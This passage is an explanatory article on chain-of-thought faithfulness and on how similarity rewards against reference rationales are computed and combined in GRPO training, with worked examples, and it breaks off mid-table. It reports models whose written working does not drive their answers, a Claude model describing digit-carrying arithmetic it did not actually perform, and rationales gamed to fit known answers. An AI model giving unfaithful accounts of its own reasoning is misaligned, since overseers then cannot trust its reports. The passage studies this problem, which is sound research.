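# Does rewarding similarity to reference rationales produce faithful reasoning or mimicry?

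## What a rationale is, and what it means for one to be faithful

A rationale is the text in which a language model explains or works out an answer. Some training methods supply a reference rationale with each training example and give the model a similarity reward, a score that rises as its own rationale gets closer to the reference. Such training reliably changes how rationales read, but it is much less clear whether it changes how the model arrives at its answers.

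Suppose we ask two models how many pencils a school has left after it buys 4 boxes of 12 and hands out 30 pencils. Both write the same working, 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 30 = 18, and both answer 18. Model A uses the 48 it wrote to calculate 18. Model B's internal state fixes the answer at 18 before it writes any working, and the working has no effect on the answer. A reader can't tell the models apart from these outputs, but an experimenter can by changing 48 to 58 in each one and letting the models continue. Model A then answers 28, while model B still answers 18.

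Both models wrote a chain of thought, which is a rationale written before the answer, so the model has that text in its context when it generates the answer. (A rationale written after the answer is not a chain of thought.) Both rationales are correct, meaning that the steps are valid and the answer is right, and both are plausible, meaning that a reader would find them convincing. Faithfulness is how accurately a rationale reflects the computation that produced the answer, and only model A's rationale is faithful. Only model A shows causal dependence, which is how much changing or removing the rationale changes the answer.

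A rationale can also have some of these properties and lack others in different ways. If model A mistakenly writes 4 × 12 = 46, it will answer 16, and its rationale will be faithful but wrong. A third model might print "multiply the first two numbers and subtract the last". If that exactly describes a crude shortcut the model used, the rationale would be faithful and, on this problem, correct, but a teacher would not accept it as an explanation. Model B could print "the answer came to me at once", which would be faithful even though deleting the sentence would not change the answer. A model's answer could also depend on its rationale without the rationale being faithful, if the model copies a number from the last line and ignores the arithmetic above it.

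Real models resemble both A and B, depending on the task. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained small classifiers on the internal activations of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, to predict the final answer partway through a chain of thought. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly calls for recall, the classifiers could often predict the answer near the start, long before a second model could predict it from the text. Stopping the reasoning early on this test saved up to 80% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) at similar accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from DeepSeek-R1's text at nearly the same pace as from its activations.

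Models, at least small ones, seem to behave more like model A on arithmetic word problems. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found that open models settled on the answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. But when Garcia gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer, those with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer 63% to 100% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter model did so about 1% of the time. So a small model can use the steps it writes to compute an answer, but still ignore the steps and take the answer from the last line when it reads a finished chain.

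### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. In the paper's example of an explanation that is plausible but not necessarily faithful, a system makes a decision and a separate component, trained on human-written explanations, produces a text to go with it. The text will tend to be plausible because the component learned to produce plausible text, but nothing in the training ties the text to the decision.

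Their paper then gives two rules for evaluation. People should not judge faithfulness by reading explanations, since a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. A test of faithfulness also should not rely on human-provided correct labels, because explanations of wrong predictions must be as testable as explanations of right ones. By the same reasoning, similarity to a reference rationale cannot measure faithfulness, because the reference records how someone else reached the answer, or could have reached it.

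That argument concerns measurement and leaves the effect of training open. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a separate component writes the explanation. With a chain of thought, the same model writes the rationale and then conditions on it to generate the answer, so a better rationale could improve the computation behind the answer. Training on reference rationales may or may not make the model use its rationale more.

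Jacovi and Goldberg also ask researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find some input where it departs from what the model did. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, likewise do not require a chain of thought to report every internal operation. They ask that it identify the factors that mattered and describe correctly how those factors led to the answer, and they break this into four conditions:

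- Causal relevance: altering a step should affect the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should rest on the stated reasoning, and not on something the text leaves out.
- Completeness: the text should disclose all the critical causes.
- Soundness: the steps should follow proper standards of inference.

The last condition fits awkwardly, as Barez and colleagues partly concede. A model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately, so the condition belongs with correctness. The second condition, if applied to the text itself, is stricter than the everyday sense of an accurate account, because it would exclude model B's statement that the answer came at once.

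Interpretability work by Lindsey and colleagues shows that a model's plausible explanation can differ from its actual computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, added 36 and 59 partly with features that behave like a lookup table, such as one for adding something near 36 to something near 60. Asked how it got the sum, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. A schoolteacher's reference rationale for 36 + 59 would also describe carrying the one, so the false report would score much higher on similarity than a true report of the lookup.

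Some papers on training use "faithful" to mean something else. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, measured it in two ways: whether the model's reasoning logically entails the reference explanation, and how a larger model rated the reasoning for coherence and correctness. Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, reported better "explanation faithfulness" based on other models' preferences between pairs of explanations, alongside answer accuracy. These measure agreement, plausibility and correctness, and none of them would distinguish model A from model B.

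### Three ways to train on rationales

The oldest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to predict each token of the reference text from the question and the reference tokens before it. For a question x and target tokens c₁, c₂, …, training lowers the sum of −log p(cₜ | x, c₁ … cₜ₋₁). The target usually gives the rationale before the answer. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (2025), a survey of this kind of training, also describes putting the answer first, which gives faster replies but loses the chance to break a problem into parts before answering. In either order, the answer may be one token among dozens, so most of the training signal comes from the wording of the explanation.

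Reinforcement learning trains a model on text it produces itself. The model attempts a question, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. With an outcome reward, the number depends only on whether the final answer is correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known case. It rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the required tags, with no constraint on what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek skipped SFT because its developers hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% without any reference rationales. A process reward scores the reasoning steps as well as the final answer.

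Training with a similarity reward is still reinforcement learning, but the scoring rule changes. An attempt scores higher the closer its rationale is to the reference, measured by shared words or by the distance between numerical representations of the two texts. Unlike SFT, this doesn't require the reference's exact tokens, so a paraphrase can score well.

Most of the recent work with either reward uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The algorithm samples several responses to the same question and compares each with the rest of its group. A response's advantage, the number that decides how hard training pushes it up or down, is

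advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

DeepSeekMath sampled 64 responses per question and DeepSeek-R1 sampled 16, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. The similarity scores below are invented, and the reference for the pencil problem is the two-line working given earlier.

| Response | Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Similarity reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
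| Same steps and nearly the same words as the reference | 18 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.9 | +1.34 |
| Counts 12, 24, 36, 48, then takes away 30 | 18 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| Gives away two full boxes and 6 more pencils, then counts the rest | 18 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.3 | −1.34 |
| Much of the reference's wording, but a slip in the subtraction | 28 | 0 | −1.73 | 0.7 | +0.45 |

The outcome rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43, and the similarity rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.22. Used alone, the similarity reward strengthens a wrong answer and weakens two right ones. Designers can add the two rewards to avoid this. Here the sum would give advantages of +1.27, +0.35, −0.12 and −1.50, which ranks the wrong answer last but still slightly discourages the correct solution that took an unusual route. If all four answers had been right, the outcome reward would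 not have distinguished between them, but the similarity reward would still have ranked them.

When GRPO uses one reward for the whole response, as in DeepSeekMath's outcome-based version, it gives every token in that response the same advantage. An outcome reward therefore reinforces the rationale along with the answer, whether or not the rationale helped produce the answer.

Developers often combine these methods. Pappone and colleagues trained a model to explain questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. They first ran SFT on tutors' explanations, then GRPO with six responses per question. The GRPO reward was the sum of rewards for similarity, a correct answer, the right format and a non-empty "thinking" block. The similarity score applied only to the explanation meant for the student, and the content of the thinking block was not scored.

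### Where reference rationales come from

People wrote the first rationales. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* describes some datasets in which annotators highlighted the words that supported a label, and others in which they explained their reasoning in sentences. This annotation is slow and expensive, so most later work automates it.

Reference rationales can also come from templates or programs. In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) ran programs, recorded what happened at each step and converted the record into prose. Such a reference describes a real computation, but one performed by the program rather than the model.

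A stronger model can also write the references for a weaker one. DeepSeek trained smaller models on the reasoning of its large ones. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) tested a similarity reward that compared a model's thinking with a larger model's trace. Developers commonly discard traces that end in a wrong answer.

Some reference rationales are label-conditioned, meaning that the model saw the correct answer before writing them. *STaR* (2022), an early example, had a model attempt problems, prompted it to justify the correct answers to those it got wrong, and then fine-tuned it on these justifications and its original successes. The practice is now routine. For *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 received a program, questions about which functions it calls, and the correct answers, then wrote "step-by-step" traces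 that became SFT targets. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) gives the usual reason for conditioning on the true answer, which is to keep mistaken intermediate reasoning out of the training data.

In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave teacher models an image, a message and human raters' verdict on whether the image was persuasive. They collected about 5,700 rationales from each teacher and report 91.6% semantic similarity between these and rationales that models wrote independently. That is reassuring about the content, but a rationale written from a known verdict is still a justification of that verdict. A model trained on such rationales learns from examples in which the reasoning was not needed to reach the answer.

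### The question, and who needs the answer

When training with a similarity reward moves a model's rationales closer to the references, the way it computes answers may change too, so that the answer now depends on the written steps and the steps describe what produced it. The model may instead be mimicking the references, reproducing their wording, order or manner without a matching change in how it computes answers. A mixture of the two is possible, and accuracy can rise in either case.

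A reward that depends only on the text cannot distinguish model A from model B, because both print the same text. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point about reward models in general, which have access to the generated tokens but not the computation behind them. If similarity training does produce more models like A, it must do so indirectly, for instance because computing through the text is the easiest way to produce both good text and right answers. Finding out whether that happens requires tests that intervene on the rationale or look inside the model.

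Many people already assume that rationales are faithful. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 217 relied on the chain of thought as an account of the model's internal computation, for example by diagnosing a model's errors from its stated reasoning. Among papers on medical AI, the count was 14 of 35.

This hardly matters for the pencil problem, because the two lines prove the answer. A reader who checks them knows that 18 is right, whichever model printed them. But most explanations that people need to check are not proofs. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. The stated grounds may be sensible and true of the defendant while the prediction rests on something else,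 and the judge cannot discover that by reading the explanation more carefully.

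## How similarity to a reference is turned into a reward

The simplest similarity rewards count the words a rationale shares with its reference. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model, the encoder, assigns to texts. Texts with related meanings get similar lists. An embedding can represent a whole explanation or a single step.

Suppose a model must take 3 from 12 and double the result, and the reference rationale is "12 minus 3 is 9 and 9 times 2 is 18". One attempt copies the pattern but gets the subtraction wrong: "12 minus 3 is 8 and 8 times 2 is 16". Another reaches the right answer in different words: "double the 9 left after taking 3 from 12 to get 18". Most metrics based on shared words give the first attempt a higher score, even though its answer is wrong.

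### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the LCS by the length of the model's text gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. The usual score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

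ROUGE-L F1 = 2 × LCS / (words in the rationale + words in the reference).

Pappone and colleagues tried this score both as a replacement for their embedding reward and as an addition to it.

The matching-block ratio is a close relative. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, computed it with a standard Python routine called SequenceMatcher. The routine finds the longest unbroken run that the two texts share, then searches the text to the left and right of that run in the same way, until nothing more matches. If the matched runs contain M elements in total and the two texts together contain T, then

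reward = 2M / T.

Elements can be characters or words, and the figures below count words. The matched runs keep the same order in both texts, so M cannot exceed the LCS. M can be smaller than the LCS when the longest run is out of order with the other shared elements.

Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts divided by the number that appear in either, so it ignores word order and repetition. The similarity reward in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* is this ratio multiplied by a penalty for repetitive output.

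| Rationale | Sound working? | ROUGE-L F1 and 2M/T (equal here) | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minus 3 is 9 and 9 times 2 is 18 | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 minus 3 is 8 and 8 times 2 is 16 | No | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| double the 9 left after taking 3 from 12 to get 18 | Yes | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 12 minus 3 is not 9 and 9 times 2 is 18 | No | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| 18 is 2 times 9 and 9 is 3 minus 12 | No | 0.45 | 1.00 |

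The wrong copy shares three runs with the reference: "12 minus 3 is", "and", and "times 2 is". These make up 8 of its 11 words, so 2M/T is 16/22, or 0.73. The correct alternative shares four words with the reference, but at most two of them are in the same order, so it scores 4/23, or 0.17. All three scores weight every word equally, so the copy's three wrong numbers lower its score no more than three harmless changes of phrasing would, and a "not" that contradicts the first step barely lowers the score. The last row is the reference written backwards, which has a Jaccard similarity of 1 even though it includes the false statement that 3 minus 12 is 9.

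*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* acknowledges part of this problem. Its Jaccard reward encourages a model to mention the right diseases and mechanisms, but does not check the logic that connects them. The paper's preferred reward narrows the comparison to the entities on a known chain of medical facts:

coverage = path words that appear in the rationale / all path words.

The reward is 1.2 × coverage, plus 0.3 if at least two path words appear. It is capped at 1.5 and includes another repetition penalty. The model can phrase everything else as it likes, but a rationale that named the right entities and denied that they were related would score just as well.

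Deng and colleagues instead shortened the texts they compared. They split a stronger model's solution into numbered steps and gave the student model the question and the steps so far. The student wrote a private monologue and then the next step. They applied the matching-block score only to the step and gave −1 to any response in the wrong format. The monologue could therefore take any style, as long as the step resembled the stronger model's. But training still shapes the monologue, because GRPO reinforces everything in a response that scores well.

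### Comparing embeddings of whole explanations

Word counts give no credit for synonyms. To get around this, *BERT as a Teacher* (2020) proposed replacing counts of shared phrases with comparisons of contextual embeddings, in which a word's numbers depend on the words around it. Most of the later designs use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

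It is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Explanations of exam questions resemble one another in tone and subject, so Pappone and colleagues found that their cosines were generally high, whether or not the explanations matched. They corrected for this by subtracting the model's similarity to an average explanation, which they got by embedding a random set from the dataset and taking the mean:

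reward = 4 × [cos(generated, reference) − cos(generated, average)].

The factor of 4 stretches the score so that it mostly falls between 0 and 1, and they report that it was never negative in practice. They added the score, unweighted, to the other parts of their reward, which include 1 for a correct answer. Without the stretch, differences in similarity would have counted for much less than a correct answer.

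The subtraction also changes what the reward favors. If all the embeddings are scaled to length 1, the formula becomes

reward = 4 × generated · (reference − average),

so an explanation scores well by pointing in the direction in which this reference differs from a typical one. Generic tutoring prose gains little, which is the purpose of the correction. A side effect is that an exact copy of the reference does not get the highest possible score. A text that exaggerated whatever made the reference distinctive could in principle beat it, although there may be no sensible explanation with such an embedding.

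### Comparing one step at a time

A single embedding of a long explanation can hide a missing or garbled step. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025), in *Chart-RVR*, trained models to answer questions about charts and compared the opening steps individually. They first moved the cosine onto a scale from 0 to 1:

s(a, b) = (1 + cos(a, b)) / 2.

The first m steps of a rationale usually gather data from the chart. The reward averages s over these steps, pairing the model's first step with the reference's first, its second with the second, and so on. It then adds one more value of s for all the remaining text taken together:

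reward = (1/m) × [s(step 1) + … + s(step m)] + s(everything after step m).

The maximum is 2. Because of the rescaling, even a step whose embedding is at right angles to the reference's gets 0.5. Sinha and colleagues say the aim is partly to keep the reasoning from drifting away from the references' style. The references are label-conditioned and come from a 72-billion-parameter model.

Pairing steps by position is fragile because if a model adds a harmless remark at the start, the steps after it are compared with the wrong reference steps. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (Gulluk and Gevaert, 2026) avoids this with dynamic time warping (DTW), which compares sequences that unfold at different speeds.

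To see how it works, picture a grid with the model's steps along one side and the reference steps along the other. Each cell has a cost, the straight-line distance between the embeddings of its two steps. A warping path begins at the cell for the two first steps and ends at the cell for the two last. Each move advances one step in the model's rationale, one in the reference, or one in both, and the path never goes back. The DTW distance is the total cost of the cheapest such path. A computer finds it by filling in the grid cell by cell, where D(i, j) is the lowest total cost of reaching cell (i, j) and c(i, j) is that cell's own cost:

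D(i, j) = c(i, j) + the smallest of D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1) and D(i−1, j−1).

Gulluk and Gevaert divide the final total by the number of reference steps and convert it into a score between 0 and 1:

reward = exp(−DTW distance / number of reference steps).

Suppose the reference has two steps, A ("12 minus 3 is 9") and B ("9 times 2 is 18"), and the model writes A, then X ("so 9 are left"), then B. Pairing by position would compare X with B. Dynamic time warping (DTW) instead matches A with A and B with B, both at zero distance, and matches X with whichever of A and B is closer. The total distance d is then the distance between X and that step, and the reward is exp(−d/2).

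DTW is sensitive to the order of steps. If the reference is A, B and the model writes B, A, the path must begin by pairing B with A and end by pairing A with B, and both mismatches add to the distance. But repeating a step exactly does not add to the distance. The sequence A, A, A, B has a distance of zero and gets the full reward of 1, because all three copies of A can match the same reference step.

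*Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) moves further from matching wording by aligning the types of reasoning activity in the model's trace with those in a teacher's. Omitting the teacher's activities lowers a score called fitness, and including activities that the teacher's trace does not support lowers a score called precision. The reward combines the two scores in a harmonic mean. A paraphrase with the same activities should score well, but a valid solution by another route still loses reward for activities the teacher did not use.

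### What embeddings fail to detect

Embeddings should score a rationale that paraphrases the reference more fairly than word counts do. Whether they would rank the correct alternative above the wrong copy in the 12-minus-3 problem depends on the encoder, but the closest published test is discouraging. *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions* (2026) used five differently phrased, correct statements about the work done by a Carnot engine, an idealized heat engine. Each statement had three variants with nearly the same wording but a conceptual error. Embeddings from a large OpenAI model grouped each correct statement with its own flawed variants rather than with the other correct statements. The researchers wrote these 20 sentences to expose the problem, so the test does not show how often it occurs with real rationales.

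Embedding models are particularly weak at comparing numbers. In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) tested whether 24 encoders give more similar embeddings to short phrases for closer quantities, such as placing "2 meters" closer to "2.5 meters" than to "7 meters". On average, the encoders got 68% of these comparisons right, where guessing would get 50%. The encoder that Gulluk and Gevaert used scored 72%, the one in *Chart-RVR* scored 70%, and a Qwen3 embedding model of the same size as Pappone and colleagues' scored 69%.

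The errors reflected how the numbers were written. In two encoders that Opitz and Michail examined closely, 2.5 was more similar to 7.5 than to 3, whether the unit was meters, kilograms, liters or seconds. To test whether the embeddings contained the right information but cosine similarity weighted it badly, they trained a linear model to predict true distances from the differences between embeddings. This raised the average score from 33 to 36, where 100 is perfect ordering and 0 is random. Larger encoders were not consistently better either, so a simple reweighting or a bigger model seems unlikely to solve the problem. A correct written calculation and a wrong one often differ only in their digits, as in the 12-minus-3 problem.

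Negation causes similar trouble. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a long sentence, one saying that additional grant funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and it rose to 0.98 when one of them was negated. According to the paper, cosine similarity handles small but important changes especially badly inside larger blocks of text. This is a reason to compare explanations step by step instead of using a single embedding of the whole explanation.

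Broader tests give less stark results than that example. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made controlled edits to sentences and recorded how often each type misled an encoder. Negating a sentence misled the encoder in 29% of cases, and replacing a word with a more general one did so in about 9%. Many of the encoders were moderately robust to negation, but *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that most general-purpose encoders failed a simple three-sentence negation test. A 29% error rate still matters if an answer depends on one negated clause. In one of Gulluk and Gevaert's medical examples, the question is whether a chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and the reference reasoning depends on the observation that there are "no obvious signs" of it.

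Encoders, by contrast, easily capture subject matter, which can obscure the mathematics. *MathNet* (2026) had encoders search a collection for a problem mathematically equivalent to a given one. Even the best encoder ranked an equivalent problem first only about 5% of the time, which the paper attributes to superficial overlap in keywords such as "triangle" or "polynomial". *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) used a language model's internal representations to track the cosine similarity between a growing chain of thought and the correct answer. The similarity generally rose as the chain grew, but it barely distinguished chains that ended correctly from those that did not. Because the comparison was with a short answer rather than a reference rationale, the result bears only indirectly on these rewards.

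There is less evidence about logical order. In *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared four ways to measure whether two partial chains of thought follow different paths. Their method starts a new branch wherever the model is unsure of the next token, extends it a little, and discards it if it is still too similar to its parent. For each measure, they tuned the similarity threshold and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target. The table gives the share of puzzles each trained model solved in one attempt.

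| Measure used to discard similar branches | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Longest ending of one branch found anywhere in the other | 74.9% |
| Edit distance (number of tokens to change) | 74.7% |
| ROUGE-L | 73.9% |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 72.9% |

Xing and colleagues suggest that embeddings did worst because encoders learn to distinguish topics and miss fine logical differences. That would fit the other findings, but the experiment measured accuracy after training, not whether the encoder detected steps in the wrong order. Embeddings also trailed ROUGE-L by only one point. DTW compensates for part of the encoder's weakness by enforcing the order of steps, but it cannot help with order inside a step, such as the difference between "12 minus 3" and "3 minus 12".

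### Adding or multiplying the answer reward

No similarity score reliably detects a wrong answer, so designers usually combine the score with a reward for a correct answer, and most add the two. Gulluk and Gevaert add their DTW score to rewards of 1 for format and 1 for an exact match with the correct answer. Sinha and colleagues use a weighted sum that also includes rewards for length, for naming the chart type and for reconstructing the chart's data table.

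Take the simplest version, a reward of 1 for a correct answer plus similarity multiplied by a weight w. With the matching-block scores from the 12-minus-3 problem, the totals are:

- the correct copy: 1 + w
- the correct alternative: 1 + 0.17w
- the wrong copy: 0.73w

The wrong copy scores higher than the correct alternative when 0.73w is greater than 1 + 0.17w, which happens once w exceeds about 1.8. A designer can prevent this by keeping w at or below 1, because similarity then adds at most 1 to the reward and cannot outweigh the point for a correct answer. But the correct copy still scores higher than the correct alternative at any positive w.

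Multiplying the rewards removes the need to choose a safe weight. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, did this when training judge models, which compare two responses and list reasons for preferring one. Another model matches the judge's reasons one-to-one with those of human experts. The rationale score is average precision, which rewards a judge for finding the experts' reasons and for listing them early. If the experts gave two reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match them, precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/3 at the second. Their sum divided by two gives a score of 0.83. Matches in second and third place would give 0.58. The final reward is

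reward = rationale score × answer reward,

where the answer reward is 1 if the judge prefers the right response and 0 if it does not. Wang and colleagues call this a gating mechanism, because a judge needs both a correct verdict and matching reasons to score well.

In the 12-minus-3 problem, multiplication gives the wrong copy 0, the correct alternative 0.17 and the correct copy 1. A wrong answer can no longer earn reward by resembling the reference. Multiplication still penalizes solving the problem another way, and a correct answer whose rationale had nothing in common with the reference would get 0, the same as a wrong answer.

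The next table puts the three responses in one GRPO group and gives their advantages.

| Response | Answer reward only | Sum, w = 1 | Sum, w = 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct copy | +0.71 | +1.33 | +1.37 | +1.40 |
| Correct alternative | +0.71 | −0.24 | −1.00 | −0.50 |
| Wrong copy | −1.41 | −1.09 | −0.37 | −0.90 |

Training on the answer alone encourages both correct responses equally. Each combined reward discourages the correct alternative, and in this group the product discourages it more than the sum with w = 1 does.

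Making w very small is only a partial remedy, because when every response in a group is correct, the answer reward drops out of the comparison and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels w. A group containing just the correct copy and the correct alternative gives advantages of +1 and −1 whether w is 2 or 0.01. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* used groups of this size, sampling two responses per question. As a model improves, more of its groups will be entirely correct, and in those groups similarity provides the whole training signal. Sinha and colleagues' version of GRPO limits the effect by never dividing by less than 1, so small differences in reward stay small.

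When every answer in a group is wrong, addition still ranks the responses by similarity. This can be useful on problems that a small model almost never solves, where an outcome reward gives it nothing to learn from. Deng and colleagues designed their step-by-step reward for such problems. Multiplication gives every response in the group 0, so the model learns nothing from it. Multiplying therefore ensures that a wrong answer never ranks above a right one, but it removes guidance on the hardest problems.

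More references would reduce the penalty for unusual solutions. *BERT as a Teacher* defines the reward as the best match with any reference in a set, so the correct alternative would score 1 if the set included it. Someone would have to anticipate that alternative and write it down. The similarity rewards that Deng, Pappone, Sinha, Gulluk and their colleagues used compare each rationale with a single reference.

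### Rewarding the likelihood of the answer instead

A different family of rewards uses a reference answer but no reference rationale. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several of them. The model reads a question p and writes a chain of thought z. The reward is then the probability π that the model would give the reference answer a* after that text, or the logarithm of that probability:

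probability reward = π(a* | p, z)

log-probability reward = log π(a* | p, z).

The model doesn't need to generate an answer for this, since a single pass over the reference answer gives its probability. In the 12-minus-3 problem, the correct copy and the correct alternative would each score according to how likely they made "18". The wrong copy would presumably make "18" unlikely, because its last number is 16. The formula doesn't compare z with another text, so unusual reasoning isn't penalized if it leads the model to the answer.

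The logarithm matters when the answer is improbable. If a better rationale raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.01, the probability reward rises by only 0.009, but the log-probability reward rises by 2.3. An exact match with a long answer, such as a written proof, is always improbable, so the plain probability gives almost no signal. The likelihood of a long answer does depend on wording, because it is computed token by token on the reference answer, much as in SFT, but the chain of thought before the answer does not have to match a reference.

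These rewards come closer than similarity to measuring whether the answer depends causally on the rationale, since the score changes only if the rationale changes the probability of the answer. Training compares several rationales for the same question, so if all of them leave the answer equally likely, none gains an advantage. But Kwiatkowski and colleagues show that the gradient of the log-probability reward, which determines how training adjusts the model, has two parts. One reinforces rationales that make the answer likely, and the other trains the model directly to give the reference answer after whatever rationale it has written. The score can therefore improve because the model has learned the answer, with no change in how it uses the rationale. A rationale consisting of only the number 18 could also score very well without explaining where the number came from.

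## The case that matching references improves reasoning

An outcome reward would also give full marks to a rationale that consisted only of the number 18. It scores only the final answer, so the text before it can be careful working or filler. Sinha and colleagues give this as a reason to reward similarity. They argue that answer rewards are sparse and easy to game, since a model can guess correctly or fit a rationale to an answer it already has. They expect a similarity reward to discourage "decorative" chains of thought and make reasoning easier to audit.

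References also contain information that answers lack. In the 12-minus-3 problem, many calculations give 18, including 12 + 6 and 3 × 6, and the answer does not show which one fits the question. A model that learns only from answers has to find the right calculation by trial and error, but the reference states it.

When every attempt at a hard problem fails, a model learns nothing from an outcome reward. If the model always goes wrong at the third of four steps, a similarity reward can still give higher scores to the attempts that got the first two right. Deng and colleagues add that penalizing every failed attempt can make training unstable.

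The arguments so far suggest that matching references improves rationales and answers, but they do not show that the rationales are faithful. If a small model cannot do a calculation without writing it down, better written steps will raise its accuracy only if it uses them. A gain in accuracy would then be indirect evidence that its answers causally depend on those steps. However, training changes the model as well as its text. A model that practices writing "12 minus 3 is 9" may get better at subtracting internally, and then answer more accurately without using what it wrote.

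### From human explanations to teacher traces

The idea is older than today's language models. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems with worked solutions written by people. Their model produced a program in which some instructions printed words of the rationale and others did arithmetic, such as counting the 1,326 ways to draw two cards from a pack. The model chose an option only after finishing the rationale. The search for a working program failed without the rationales to guide it, because there were too many possible programs. When guided by the rationales, the model was twice as accurate as the baseline.

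Ling and colleagues called their rationales "more faithful" than explanations composed after a decision. They had better grounds for this claim than most later work, because the program calculated some of the numbers it printed. But the design allowed a program to print an option letter that its calculations did not support.

*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) extended the approach to ordinary language. It added explanations to a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs, each labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers saw the correct label and explained it in a sentence. One explanation for a contradiction was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

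The dataset was known to allow shortcuts, because certain words in the second sentence tend to go with certain labels. A classifier that saw only the second sentence got 66 of 100 test labels right. A similar model trained to write explanations from only the second sentence got about 7 of 100 right. This supports the claim that reference explanations constrain a model more than answers do, since a shortcut that produces the right label rarely produces the right explanation.

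Camburu and colleagues then compared two designs. In the first, a network predicted the label and wrote an explanation for it. In the second, one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone.

| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 84.0% | 35% |
| Explanation first | 81.6% | 50% |
| Explanation first, with an attention mechanism | 81.7% | 64% |

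The researchers graded explanations by hand for 100 test pairs, but for the label-first design they counted only the 80 pairs with a correct label. Explaining first lowered accuracy by about two points but produced better explanations. It also guaranteed that the label depended causally on the explanation, because the second network received only the explanation. The explanation could still be unfaithful, because the first network could choose a label internally and then write in the style typical of that label. A classifier given only the human explanations could identify the label 97% of the time.

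The same study gave early evidence that similarity scores can be misleading. The label-first explanations scored 22.4 on BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, while human explanations of the same pairs scored 22.5 against one another. The model matched the references about as closely as people matched each other, although two-thirds of its explanations were wrong. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and relied on human grading.

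Later researchers replaced human explanations with traces from stronger models. In their review of this work, Deng and colleagues describe SFT on such traces as highly effective at passing on problem-solving skills, often with small datasets. They also note that student models can overfit to a teacher's flaws, and that small models struggle to learn from very complex traces.

### Explanations that judges prefer

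Pappone and colleagues tested whether an embedding reward produces better explanations than the alternatives. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model that already wrote Italian, trained it further on 28 textbooks, and then ran SFT on tutors' explanations of medical entrance questions. Finally, they ran 1,000 steps of GRPO with different rewards for the explanation. Three language models compared pairs of anonymous explanations for soundness, clarity, completeness and focus. The researchers converted these comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players.

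| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
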